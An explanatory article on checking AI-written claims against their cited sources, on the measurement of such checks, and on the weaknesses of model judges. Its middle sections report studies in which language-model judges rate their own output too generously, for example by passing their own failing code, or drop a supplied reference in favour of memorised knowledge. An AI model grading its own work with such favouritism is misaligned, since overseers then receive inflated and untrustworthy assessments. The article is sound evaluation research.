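# Checking AI-generated claims against source documents without a model as judge

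## What does it mean to check a claim against a source without a model judge?

Checking a claim against a source means deciding whether a document supports a statement that cites it. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI research assistants, have made this task much bigger because they write long reports with a reference after almost every sentence. Many of those references are misleading. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write cited research reports. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but only 39% to 77% of the claims passed a comparison with the page's content. Onweller and colleagues made that comparison as most people now do, by prompting another general-purpose language model, called a model judge, for a verdict. Model judges make errors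 of their own, including a tendency to favour their own writing, which is a reason to find out how well other methods work: looking a reference up in a catalogue, searching the source for quoted words, comparing numbers, or running a small classifier trained for this one job.

A chatbot might write, "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released." *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) pairs this sentence with a short passage from Wikipedia, which gives Harrison's dates as 25 February 1943 to 29 November 2001 and says that "Wonderwall Music", his debut solo album, came out in November 1968. The sentence is the claim, a statement that a source could support or fail to support, and the passage is the source. The source supports the claim, because Harrison turned 25 in February 1968, but it never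 states his age. A program that searched the passage for "25" would find only the day of the month he was born, so it would be right by accident. If the chatbot had written "29 years old" instead, the same program would have found a match in the date of his death.

### Support and truth

A source supports a claim if a reader who accepts the source must also accept the claim. Rashkin and colleagues turned this into a test that annotators with no background in linguistics could apply. A statement is attributable to a source passage P if a generic hearer would affirm it "with a chosen level of confidence" once "According to P" is put in front of it. Under the full definition, the system that wrote the statement must itself point to P, and the statement must be interpretable in its context and be a declarative sentence once rewritten to stand alone. A question therefore cannot be attributable,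 and neither can "the band was The Beatles" in a conversation where nobody has mentioned a band.

The clause about confidence makes support a weaker standard than logical proof. Even in the Harrison pair, the reader has to assume that "his debut solo album" means Harrison's, and readers differ in how much they are willing to assume. In the same study, pairs of trained annotators agreed on attribution in 88% to 92% of cases, depending on the task. They agreed less often with two of the study's authors, who were stricter. In the question-answering data, most of those disagreements were about names, such as whether the "Adams" in the source was the John Adams in the claim.

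Human annotators agreed less in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025). Human judges graded thousands of cited sentences as fully, partly or not supported, and another human judge re-graded 537 of them. Agreement between the humans was only 0.07 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The new judge agreed more with the study's model judge, at 0.27. The re-grading was meant to explain disagreements, so the 0.07 may exaggerate how much careful readers differ. Still, the error rate of any automatic check measures how often it differs from human labels, and those labels are themselves uncertain.

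The "according to" test doesn't depend on whether P is right. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately avoid judging whether a statement is factual and leave the quality of the source to other measures. *TRUE* (2022), which pools 11 human-labelled datasets, also sets aside real-world truth, because people's judgements of it depend on what they know and believe. A source can therefore support a false claim. If the Wikipedia passage misdated the album to 1978, it would support the false claim that Harrison was 35. True claims can also lack support, and this is common in practice. Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation*, describe studies of automatic summaries in which more than half of the people, places and other entities that the summariser had added without support were correct. A check against a source measures only consistency with that source, which researchers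 often call "faithfulness", and not consistency with the world, which they often call "factuality".

### The four steps of a check

Whether a person or a program does it, checking a claim against a source takes four steps: isolating the claim, finding the relevant passage, comparing the two, and deciding on a verdict.

Isolating the claim is harder than it looks because its meaning can depend on the surrounding text. In the dialogue behind the Harrison example, the system's words are "he was 25 years old", which no passage can support until someone fills in who and when. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ContextCheck*, describe a reply that compares two phones and then adds "Its body is made of titanium." One phone has a titanium body and the other an aluminium one, so the verdict depends on which phone "its" refers to.

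A single sentence can also contain several claims. *MiniCheck* (2024) gives the example of a summary sentence to the effect that airlines blame weather and labour problems beyond their control, but that experts disagree. In the source interview, the airlines' critic accepts the weather explanation and disputes only the labour problems. One of the sentence's four claims is therefore unsupported, which makes the sentence as a whole unsupported. The evidence for splitting such sentences before checking them is weak. In *MiniCheck*'s tests, splitting raised GPT-4's score as a judge from 75.3 to 75.6, lowered the score of the paper's own best classifier from 74.7 to 73.3, and required two to four times as many comparisons.

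A supposedly model-free check can also end up using a model to isolate the claims. In *LLMpedia* (2026), an evaluation of machine-written encyclopedia articles, a prompted model extracts up to ten claims from each article before any comparison begins. Onweller and colleagues instead use a rule-based program that parses the report's markup, splits the text into sentences, and attaches a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it. Anyone can reproduce the result, though the rule will presumably link some sentences to sources that were not meant to support them.

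Finding the relevant passage may be trivial if the source is one paragraph, but it may be most of the work if the source is a directory of result files. The way a checker finds and selects passages affects the verdict. The pipeline in *LLMpedia* retrieves evidence using only the name of the article's subject, so that the article's wording cannot bias the search towards passages that support it. Thakur and colleagues allowed systems to cite up to 20 passages for a sentence but had the resources to judge only the first, so a sentence that relied on its second citation could fail for that reason alone.

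The last two steps, comparison and decision, are easy to confuse. *MiniCheck* defines the comparison as a function M(D, c), which equals 1 if document D supports claim c and 0 if it does not. When there are several documents, the largest value counts, so one supporting document is enough. This assumes that a single document can support the whole claim. If one document gives Harrison's birth date and another gives the album's release date, a claim about his age at the release would fail against each of them unless someone first joined the two texts. Most checks produce a score and convert it to 0 or 1 with a threshold (0.5 in this case). Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for another without changing the comparison.

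The comparison and the decision can use different methods. In *GauntletScore* (2026), models make the comparison and a fixed Bayesian formula makes the decision. The formula starts from even odds, weighs the recorded answers and caps the influence of any one of them. Some institutions want a person to decide. According to the same paper, the Tenth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, proposed in September 2026 that a human verify the authorities, quotations and citations in every filing prepared with generative AI.

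### Methods, from least to most learned judgement

Methods differ mostly in how they compare a claim with its source. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) found 300 evaluation metrics in 134 papers and sorted them into six methods: human evaluation, word overlap, retrieval, similarity of meaning, entailment and model judges. The paper does not rank the methods, but the natural order for this question is by how much learned judgement each one contains.

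The rule-based check is at the bottom. It is a fixed procedure with no learned parts that gives the same verdict every time. It can confirm that the exact words "Wonderwall Music" occur in the passage. It could also confirm Harrison's age, but only if a programmer had anticipated claims about ages and written in the subtraction. A positive result shows only that the text passed the specific test in the rule. *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (Nanyonga, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026) checked whether quotations that a model had pulled from accident reports occurred there verbatim, and notes that a match shows that the words are in the source, not whether they support anything.

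A search index ranks passages by their closeness to a query. Older indexes count shared words, while newer ones compare learned numerical representations of meaning. Either kind should find the Wikipedia passage when the Harrison sentence is the query, but would probably rank it about as high if the sentence had his age wrong, because an index measures only closeness of topic.

An entailment model is a classifier trained on pairs of texts to predict whether one follows from the other. It is the first method on the scale that tests for support directly. The next method up is the prompted model judge, which can do the subtraction and write out its reasoning, but can also answer from what it learned about the Beatles in training. For this reason, the prompt in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) tells each judge to use only the supplied evidence.

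An entailment model is also a learned model, so calling it an alternative to a model judge needs some justification. The best one in *MiniCheck* has only 770 million parameters, was trained on 35,000 examples, and does nothing but score a claim against a document. It came within a point of GPT-4 on the paper's benchmark at less than a four-hundredth of the cost. It takes no prompt, so its verdicts cannot change with prompt wording, and its errors on a labelled set of claims are a fair guide to its errors on similar claims.

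On the other hand, it gives no reasons, as its developers concede, and it may have inherited some of GPT-4's blind spots, because they used GPT-4 to generate and filter much of its training data. The checker in *ContextCheck* is hard to distinguish from a model judge. Yin and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model, and trained it partly on labels that three model judges had agreed on. One version writes out its reasoning before it answers. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* also uses Llama 3.1 8B, but with a prompt and no further training, so there the model is plainly a judge.

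A workable definition of a model judge is a general model prompted to decide whether a source supports a claim. A classifier trained specifically for that question, such as an entailment model, then counts as an alternative. This distinction is provisional, because it would matter very little if these classifiers failed on the same claims as prompted judges, and about as often.

### Measuring how well a check does

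Suppose a check runs over 100 claims, and careful readers have already established that the sources support 80 of them. The counts are invented.

| | Check accepts | Check does not accept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source supports the claim | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Source does not support the claim | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 44 | 56 | 100 |

The 4 unsupported claims that the check accepted are false acceptances. The 40 supported claims that it did not accept are false rejections, if someone treats every claim the check did not accept as having failed. Precision is the share of accepted claims that the source supports (40 of 44, or 91%). Recall is the share of supported claims that the check accepts (40 of 80, or 50%). Coverage is the share of all claims that the check accepts (44 of 100, or 44%), which an editor no longer has to review.

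Plain accuracy is a poor summary when most claims are supported. On this batch, a check that accepted every claim would be 80% accurate, while the one in the table is 56% accurate. *MiniCheck* uses balanced accuracy instead, which averages the accuracy on supported claims and the accuracy on unsupported ones. By this measure, the check in the table scores ½ × (40/80 + 16/20) = 65%, while accepting every claim scores 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

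Precision depends on the proportion of supported claims in the batch. If the same check receives 50 supported and 50 unsupported claims and errs at the same rates, it accepts 25 supported claims and 10 unsupported ones, and its precision drops from 91% to 71%. Recall and balanced accuracy stay the same. A precision figure measured on one company's reports may therefore mean little for another's.

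Recall and precision also depend on which texts a study counts as positives. *TRUE* counts the inconsistent texts, so its recall is the share of inconsistent texts that a check flags. By that convention, the check in the table has a recall of 80% (it flagged 16 of the 20 inconsistent texts) and a precision of 29% (16 of the 56 texts it flagged were inconsistent).

### "Not verified" and "false"

The sources support 40 of the 56 claims in the "does not accept" column, and only the other 16 (29%) are unsupported. Someone who reported all 56 as unsupported would be wrong about most of them.

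In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) built a rule-based checker that traces the numbers in AI-written research papers to the experiments' result files. Human annotators agreed with 78 of the 85 certificates it issued, but it certified only 23% of the claims. Among the claims it did not certify, the annotators could trace 57% in one sample and 72% in another. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore treat a missing certificate as a reason to send the claim to a person. They don't call a number fabricated even when no file contains it, since the AI system may have computed the value without saving it.

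A check can fail to verify a claim because the source contradicts it, because the source doesn't address it, or because the check missed support that was there. *TRUE* includes an example of a contradiction, in which a news text gives the activist Phyllis Schlafly's age at death as 92 and a machine summary gives it as 87. If the summary had instead named her birthplace, which the text doesn't mention, the claim would have been unsupported but not contradicted. A claim can be called false only if the source contradicts it and the source is assumed to be right.

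Many published scores do not separate claims that the source contradicts from claims that it does not mention. *MiniCheck* puts both in one "unsupported" class because contradictions are rare in its benchmark. Onweller and colleagues give a zero to both, and also to claims about which the judge is uncertain. A single class is enough for an editor who will print only what the source supports, but the 23% to 61% of claims that failed in Onweller and colleagues' study cannot be read as a rate of falsehood.

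*LLMpedia* counts supported, refuted and undecidable claims separately but leaves the undecidable ones out when calculating precision. An article with 60 supported claims, 5 refuted ones and 35 with insufficient evidence would score 92%.

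## Do model judges favour their own writing, and what else sways them?

In Onweller and colleagues' study, a model judge decided which claims passed. The judge in such a test may be the model that wrote the text, or a closely related one. If it passes its own writing too easily, the score will be too high, and running the judge again will not reveal the error.

Researchers saw signs that model judges favour their own writing soon after they began grading chatbots with GPT-4 in 2023. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 2 judge summaries, and the models disproportionately favoured their own over those of other models and of people. To look for the cause, they trained models further to make them better or worse at recognising their own summaries. Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its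 own output more than its quality justifies, rose and fell in proportion to this ability. This suggested that the models preferred a text because they recognised it as theirs. Some researchers took the result as a sign of situational awareness, meaning a model's knowledge of what it is and of its situation.

### Better answers and random votes

A judge may also prefer its own answers because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B. A panel of three unrelated models preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time. Qwen picked its own answers 52.3% of the time, so it slightly undervalued them relative to the panel. Llama picked Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time, so comparing only the two models' verdicts could have suggested mild favouritism by either one.

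Chen and colleagues therefore measure self-preference as the share of wins a judge gives itself minus the share the panel gives it. The panel is an imperfect standard, since it agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 comparisons. By this measure, larger models show less bias. The bias was 41.7 percentage points for Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, and 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter version. They recommend large models as judges for this reason.

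A judge that guesses can also look biased. Suppose a weak model's answer is the better one on 10 of 100 questions, and the model picks at random when it judges. It will choose its own answer about 50 times, 40 more than it should, without any preference for its own writing. This 40-point excess is close to the 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B.

### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for guessing. They start by splitting a judge's votes for itself into earned and unearned ones, using a reference verdict on which answer is better. For code, the reference comes from running the program; for mathematics and multiple-choice questions, from matching the answer; and for open-ended tasks, from other models. Let A be the share of questions on which the judge's own answer is better, E the rate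 at which it votes for itself on those questions, and U the rate at which it votes for itself on the rest. Then

bias = (1 − A) × U − A × (1 − E).

The first term is undeserved credit the judge gives, and the second is deserved credit it withholds. For the coin-tossing judge, A is 0.1 and both rates are 0.5, so the bias is 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40.

Only U can contain harmful self-preference, but a high U doesn't prove it, since a judge that tosses a coin has a U of 50%. Roytburg and colleagues take each question on which the judge's own answer lost to a rival answer. They replace the judge's answer with one from another model that also lost to that rival, and ask the judge to vote again. If the judge votes for the other model's losing answer as often as for its own, it is judging that question poorly rather than favouring itself. If it votes for its own more often, the difference counts as self-preference.

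The test covered 9 datasets and 16 models and reproduced four earlier studies. Qwen2.5-0.5B voted almost at random. On open-ended instructions, it chose its own losing answers 49.8% of the time and other models' losing answers 50.0% of the time.

The paper describes its headline figure, 89.6%, in two incompatible ways. In the abstract, it is the share of total self-preference covered by the results that stay significant, but in the introduction, it is the share accounted for by uncertainty in the judge. The results support the introduction. The control reduced measured self-preference by 68% on questions about truthfulness, 79% on open-ended instructions and 99% on mathematics, and the conclusion gives the part that exceeds the control as 10.4%. So about nine tenths of the apparent bias also appears when the judge evaluates an answer it didn't write.

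The remaining tenth is spread unevenly across the 54 combinations of judge and dataset, 28 of which still show a statistically significant excess. The table gives the size of the excess in percentage points.

| Judge | Significant excess for its own losing answers | No significant excess |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | maths 20.0, general knowledge 19.3, code 10.3 | |
| Qwen2.5-32B | general knowledge 17.1, maths 12.4, instructions 11.9 | code |
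| Qwen2.5-14B | general knowledge 12.9, instructions 9.2, code 6.9 | maths |
| Qwen2.5-7B | truthfulness 11.7, general knowledge 10.3, code 6.6, instructions 4.9, translation 3.1 | maths, reading |
| Qwen2.5-3B | general knowledge 2.8 | maths, code, instructions |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.5B | | instructions |
| Llama 3.3 70B | general knowledge 23.3, code 9.0 | maths |
| Llama 3.1 70B | general knowledge 7.3, code 6.5 | maths |
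| Llama 3.1 8B | truthfulness 9.1, instructions 6.8, translation 3.1, code 1.0 | maths, general knowledge, reading |
| Llama 3.2 3B | | maths, general knowledge, code |
| Llama 4 Scout | reading 6.5 | |
| Gemma 2 27B | code 8.4 | maths, general knowledge |
| Gemma 2 9B | instructions 22.9, truthfulness 12.3, translation 8.1 | maths, general knowledge, code |
| GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo | | news summaries |

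Some of these numbers are based on little data. Qwen2.5-72B's 20-point excess in mathematics, for example, comes from just 20 questions, the ones it got wrong.

The bottom row covers the kind of summaries on which Panickssery and colleagues built their case. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo voted for other models' losing summaries 18 to 23 points more often than for their own. This doesn't establish a bias against their own work, because the substitute summaries may have been better. The substitutes for GPT-4's summaries came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3, and each only had to lose to the same rival as the summary it replaced. Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and they got consistent results from two stricter matching methods, one of which accepted only substitutes with the same wrong answer as the judge's.

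The table also reverses the finding about size. On open-ended instructions, where Roytburg and colleagues reused Chen and colleagues' data, the three smallest Qwen models show no excess, while the 7B, 14B and 32B versions show 4.9, 9.2 and 11.9 points. Both results can be right because the two measures differ. Chen and colleagues' score takes the unearned credit a judge gives its own answers and subtracts the merit it fails to recognise in them, over all questions. A strong model's answers usually deserve to win, so it has few chances to receive unearned credit. Larger models favour themselves more when their own text is wrong, and those are the cases that matter to someone using a judge to catch bad claims.

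### Telling the judge who wrote the text

Even this control compares texts that differ in style and quality. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested self-preference without having the models write anything. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 one-sentence descriptions. The same models then rated all 300 selections on a seven-point scale without being told which model had made them. Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than the others, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same score, the average self-preference was 0.003 points.

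In a second experiment, each selection carried a label, either "your own selection" or "another language model", and half of the labels were false. Selections with the "own" label averaged about 4.9 and those with the "other" label about 4.5, whichever model had made them. All ten judges gave higher average scores to selections labelled as their own.

Rating story ingredients is a matter of taste, so authorship labels may affect these ratings more than they affect verdicts on whether a source supports a claim. The judge's prompt should still leave out who wrote the claim, since omitting it has no downside. When a model checks its own answer later in the same conversation, the conversation history in effect labels the answer as its own.

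### From preferences to yes-or-no verdicts

Panickssery and colleagues' experiments, Chen and colleagues' measurements and Roytburg and colleagues' control mostly or entirely involve choosing between two texts, whereas a source check requires a yes or no about one claim. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) come closer to this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They studied rubric grading, in which a judge decides whether a text meets each criterion on a list, and they chose criteria that a program can also check, such as "no commas". They counted how often each judge wrongly passed criteria that a text had failed. They then divided the judge's rate of such errors on its own texts by its rate on texts by unrelated models, so 1 means no self-preference.

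On simple writing instructions, 11 of 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but only two of the results were statistically significant. On programming problems, where the judge had to predict whether a program would pass a hidden test, most ratios were clearly above 1, including 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.0 for GPT-oss-120B and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5's ratio is less serious than it sounds because the model was right about 97% of the tests, and a large multiple of a very small error rate can still be small.

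Harder problems could explain part of this, since a model that programs well fails mainly on tests that are also difficult to grade. But GPT-5's ratio was still about 14 among the hardest problems. A model may also have misunderstood a problem in the same way when writing the program and when grading, which would be a repeated mistake rather than favouritism. For source checking, the distinction matters little, because a model that misread a passage when it wrote a claim is a bad choice to check that claim, whether or not it recognises its own style.

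Pombal and colleagues also found that the bias was much more severe in pairwise comparison than in rubric grading, so the pairwise results probably overstate the problem for support verdicts. But the bias can still appear in rubric grading when the criteria are vaguer. On a benchmark of medical conversations, GPT-5 scored itself about 4.6 points out of 100 higher than a panel of judges did, after an adjustment for its general leniency, and the small Gemma 3 4B scored itself about 11 points higher. A majority vote of five judges from different developers reduced self-preference on the writing instructions but did not eliminate it, and voting helps only to the extent that the judges make different errors.

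*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring self-preference in judgments of support. Nine models rated one another's answers and summaries on six qualities, including faithfulness to the input, and trained people rated the same texts. Overall, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own texts higher than the human ratings warranted, and the GPT and Claude judges also favoured their model families. On faithfulness, however, Mistral Large rated its own texts more generously than it did on other qualities, while Llama 3 8B marked its own down sharply. These ratings were on a five-point scale, and none of these studies measures self-preference in a yes-or-no verdict on whether a source supports a claim.

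### How FACTS Grounding chose its judges

FACTS Grounding, a well-known benchmark from Google DeepMind and partners, depends on such verdicts. It gives a model a request and a document of up to 32,000 tokens (word fragments), and model judges then decide whether the document supports everything in the response. The original version, described in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), combined the verdicts of Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to limit the bias of any one judge.

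For the second version, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, tested candidate judges on 320 responses with human ratings. They replaced the three old judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and slightly changed the prompt. Their published precision and recall imply that human raters found 252 responses grounded and 68 ungrounded, and that the judges made the following errors.

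| Judge | Prompt | Grounded responses it rejected (of 252) | Ungrounded responses it accepted (of 68) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | old | 3 | 58 |
| GPT-4o | old | 29 | 48 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | old | 54 | 49 |
| GPT-5 | old | 18 | 49 |
| GPT-5 | new | 69 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | new | 42 | 35 |

The old judges accepted most of the ungrounded responses. The new ones catch more of them, although Gemini 2.5 Flash still accepts about half. Both new judges have lower plain accuracy (76% and 72%) than a judge that accepted everything, which would score 79%. Cheng and colleagues selected them by a measure that gives grounded and ungrounded responses equal weight, which is sensible when so few responses are ungrounded. Their balanced accuracy works out at 66% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 70% for GPT-5. The task is hard because a single unsupported claim makes a long response ungrounded.

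Cheng and colleagues average the verdicts of two judges to counter self-preference, but averaging only halves the bonus a judge gives to its own family. Claude models get no family bonus from either judge. Three Gemini models and GPT-5 took the top four places for grounding in the published results, which could reflect either family bias or better models. Other OpenAI models scored well below Claude Opus 4.5 (50% for GPT-5.1 and 36% for o3, against 62%), so any family bonus is too small to decide the ranking by itself.

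### Rewording the prompt

The table lists GPT-5 twice, with only the prompt changed. Slightly modifying the prompt cut the model's false acceptances from 49 to 22 but raised its false rejections from 18 to 69. As a result, the share of responses it judged to be grounded fell from 88% to 64%.

Cheng and colleagues changed the prompt to change the verdicts. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) tested whether verdicts change when the prompt is reworded but its meaning stays the same. They wrote five versions of each judge prompt and had people confirm that the versions described the same task. One version uses the question "Is the response understandable?", while another uses the
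phrase "clear and easy to comprehend". They gave the prompts to five models with randomness turned almost off. They measured agreement with a form of kappa for more than two raters.

When the wording was fixed, the judges' repeated runs agreed at 0.89. Across the five wordings, their agreement averaged 0.40 over all tasks, while people given the same rewordings agreed at 0.80. The judges were more consistent at source checking than at the other tasks. When they rated from 1 to 5 how well some evidence supported an answer, agreement across wordings averaged 0.69, ranging from 0.55 for GPT-4o to 0.90 for Kimi K2.5. The loss of agreement was significant only for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. Rewording therefore does affect support ratings, but how much depends heavily on the model, and a team can measure the effect on its own judge in an afternoon.

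Rewording the prompt can also change which system appears best. When the judges graded answers against a reference answer, 43% of rank positions changed between prompts, and GPT-4o placed anywhere from first to third. Subasic and colleagues did not run this ranking test for judgments of support.

They propose asking the question in all five wordings and keeping a verdict only if more than half agree. On three datasets, this raised the correlation with human scores to 0.55–0.63, compared with 0.42–0.49 for the usual prompt. Part of the gain presumably comes from leaving out difficult items, since 41% of the items with more than two possible scores had no majority verdict. In a source check, those items would be good ones for a person to review.

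For yes-or-no questions, the usual prompt matched the majority answer 95% of the time, and Subasic and colleagues conclude that asking again is unnecessary. That may be too optimistic for source checking, because chance-corrected agreement was lower on their yes-or-no tasks than on the others. If most answers are "yes" under any wording, the prompts will give the same answer for nearly every claim but can still differ on which few claims fail.

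### Remembered knowledge

A source check also requires a judge to set aside what it learned in training. Lee, Hwang and colleagues tested whether judges can do this in *Judging Against the Reference* (2026). They took questions with a known answer and replaced the reference answer with a wrong one. If the original was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, the replacement might be either Jens Lehmann, who was also a goalkeeper, or a random person from elsewhere in the dataset. The judge then had to mark an answer correct if it matched the reference it was given, and incorrect otherwise. Half of the answers matched.

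With the true references, nearly all of the judges' verdicts were right. On science questions, random replacement references cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 98.5% to 49.8% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 96.0% to 36.2%. The most common error was rejecting an answer that matched the reference. Llama must also have made the opposite error, because even if it had rejected every matching answer, its accuracy could have fallen to 36.2% only if it accepted at least 28% of the answers that contradicted the reference. In a source check, this second error would mean accepting a true claim that the source does not support.

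The drop probably happens because the judge relies on what it has memorised. When Lee and colleagues chose a replacement that matched the judge's own wrong answer, the drop almost disappeared. The drop was larger when the replacement was a famous person, and larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly. A judge is therefore more likely to follow a source that reports last month's figures than one that contradicts a textbook.

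Lee and colleagues conclude that larger models are no safer, which is true of the ordinary models they compared. Models that reason before answering did much better. On the same science questions, Qwen3 30B fell by 49 points, its reasoning version by 14, and GPT-5 by 2. GPT-5 lost no more than 3 points on any of the four datasets.

Instructions helped less. Telling GPT-4o more firmly to follow the reference cut its loss on the science questions only from 49 points to 34. Prompts that tell a judge to use only the supplied evidence, like the one in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, are therefore not reliable on their own. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step increased the loss to 66 points, although it reduced the loss when the replacement was plausible.

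In all of these tests, the judge compared a short answer with a reference answer, and Lee and colleagues caution that they have not shown the same failure in fact verification. A judge might attend more closely to a full passage than to a single name. A tester can easily repeat the experiment with passages by changing a well-known fact in the source, writing one claim that follows the altered text and one that states the truth, and seeing which of them the judge accepts.

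## Do different models make the same mistakes?

People often deal with an unreliable judge by asking several and going with the majority. The mathematical case for this is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785. If every voter is right more often than not, and the voters err independently, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the panel grows and approaches certainty.

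Suppose three judges each give the right verdict on 80% of claims. If their errors are independent, all three are right on 0.8³ = 51.2% of claims and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%, so the majority is right on 89.6%. With nine such judges, the majority would be right on 98%. But if the three judges always fail on the same claims, the majority is right on only 80%, and the two extra judges add cost without improving accuracy. Overlap has an even larger effect on unanimous errors, which are easy to miss because there is no disagreement to prompt a review. All three judges would be wrong on 0.8% of claims if their errors were independent and on 20% if they always failed on the same claims.

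### Nine judges, about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured where a real panel falls between these extremes. The task was natural language inference, deciding whether one short text follows from another, which is close to checking a claim against a source. The nine judges came from seven model families: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, two Llama 4 models, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Each judged 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI the possible answers are entailment, neutral and contradiction, while in AlphaNLI the judge chooses which of two hypotheses is the better explanation. One hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli took their most common answer as correct.

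For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors. A value of 0 means that two judges fail together no more often than their error rates predict, and 1 means that they fail on exactly the same items. The mean over the 36 pairs on MNLI, the main dataset, was 0.391. The effective number of judges is then

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) × mean correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

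The formula comes from survey sampling. It gives n_eff, the number of independent judges whose average error would vary as much as the panel's. Five judges already provide 1.96 effective votes, and adding similar judges would hardly help, because n_eff can never exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

Kohli also simulated a panel of independent judges, because n_eff doesn't measure how often a majority is right. Each simulated judge had the same error rates as a real one on easy, medium and hard items, with difficulty measured by how much the human annotators disagreed. The table compares the real and simulated panels. It also includes RewardBench, a benchmark in which judges choose the better of two answers.

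| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Accuracy of the nine-judge majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Accuracy if errors were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Shortfall in points | 22.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 | 6.8 |

All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI items, but they were wrong on 29 of those (9.1%). Independent judges would probably have made no unanimous errors.

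Weighting the votes did not close the gap. A standard method that estimates each judge's reliability from the pattern of agreement, without seeing the correct answers, scored 70.7% on MNLI, slightly worse than a plain majority. Weighting judges by their known accuracy scored 72.2%. Across the four datasets, neither method closed more than 11% of the gap. A third scheme, which based the weights on the correlations, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority on AlphaNLI. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the mean correlation on MNLI to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

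### Ambiguous items, human panels and newer models

Some of these shared errors may be reasonable answers to items on which people disagree. A third of each sample came from the items with the most disagreement, and at least 80% of the annotators agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 MNLI items. If 45 people answer "neutral" and 40 answer "entailment", nine judges that answer "entailment" all count as wrong, though many careful readers would agree with them. Every judge was wrong on 51 MNLI items. Of these, 36 came from the most disputed third, and on average 35% of the annotators had chosen the panel's answer. So part of the 22-point shortfall comes from judges giving the minority answer where people really disagree.

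Ambiguity does not explain most of the correlation, however. On the 179 clearer items, n_eff was still only 2.67, and it was lowest on RewardBench, which has fixed answers.

People don't err independently either, so 2.18 should be compared with the equivalent figure for human annotators rather than with nine. Kohli estimates the effective number of human annotators at 5.79, 4.78 and 4.03 on the three inference datasets, using ten labels per item. Even these figures overstate how independent people's errors are. The same annotators set the standard, so a mistake that most of them make counts as the right answer. Kohli also drew the ten labels at random from each item's totals, which hides any tendency of particular annotators to think alike. The models probably share more errors than people do, but the gap is probably smaller than the roughly twofold difference suggests.

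Models newer than these judges also tend to get the same questions wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on questions that a program could grade. The mean error correlation was 0.464 on a mix of easier benchmarks and 0.382 on a harder one. By Kohli's formula, the 15 models were equivalent to 2.0 independent models on the easier mix and 2.4 on the harder benchmark.

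In a larger pool of 67 models that also included GPT-5.5, every model failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, so no vote among their answers could have been right on those problems. The average pairwise correlation predicts only about 7 such problems, so it understates how often all the models fail together. A few of the 17 may have faulty answer keys, and the models were answering questions rather than judging claims.

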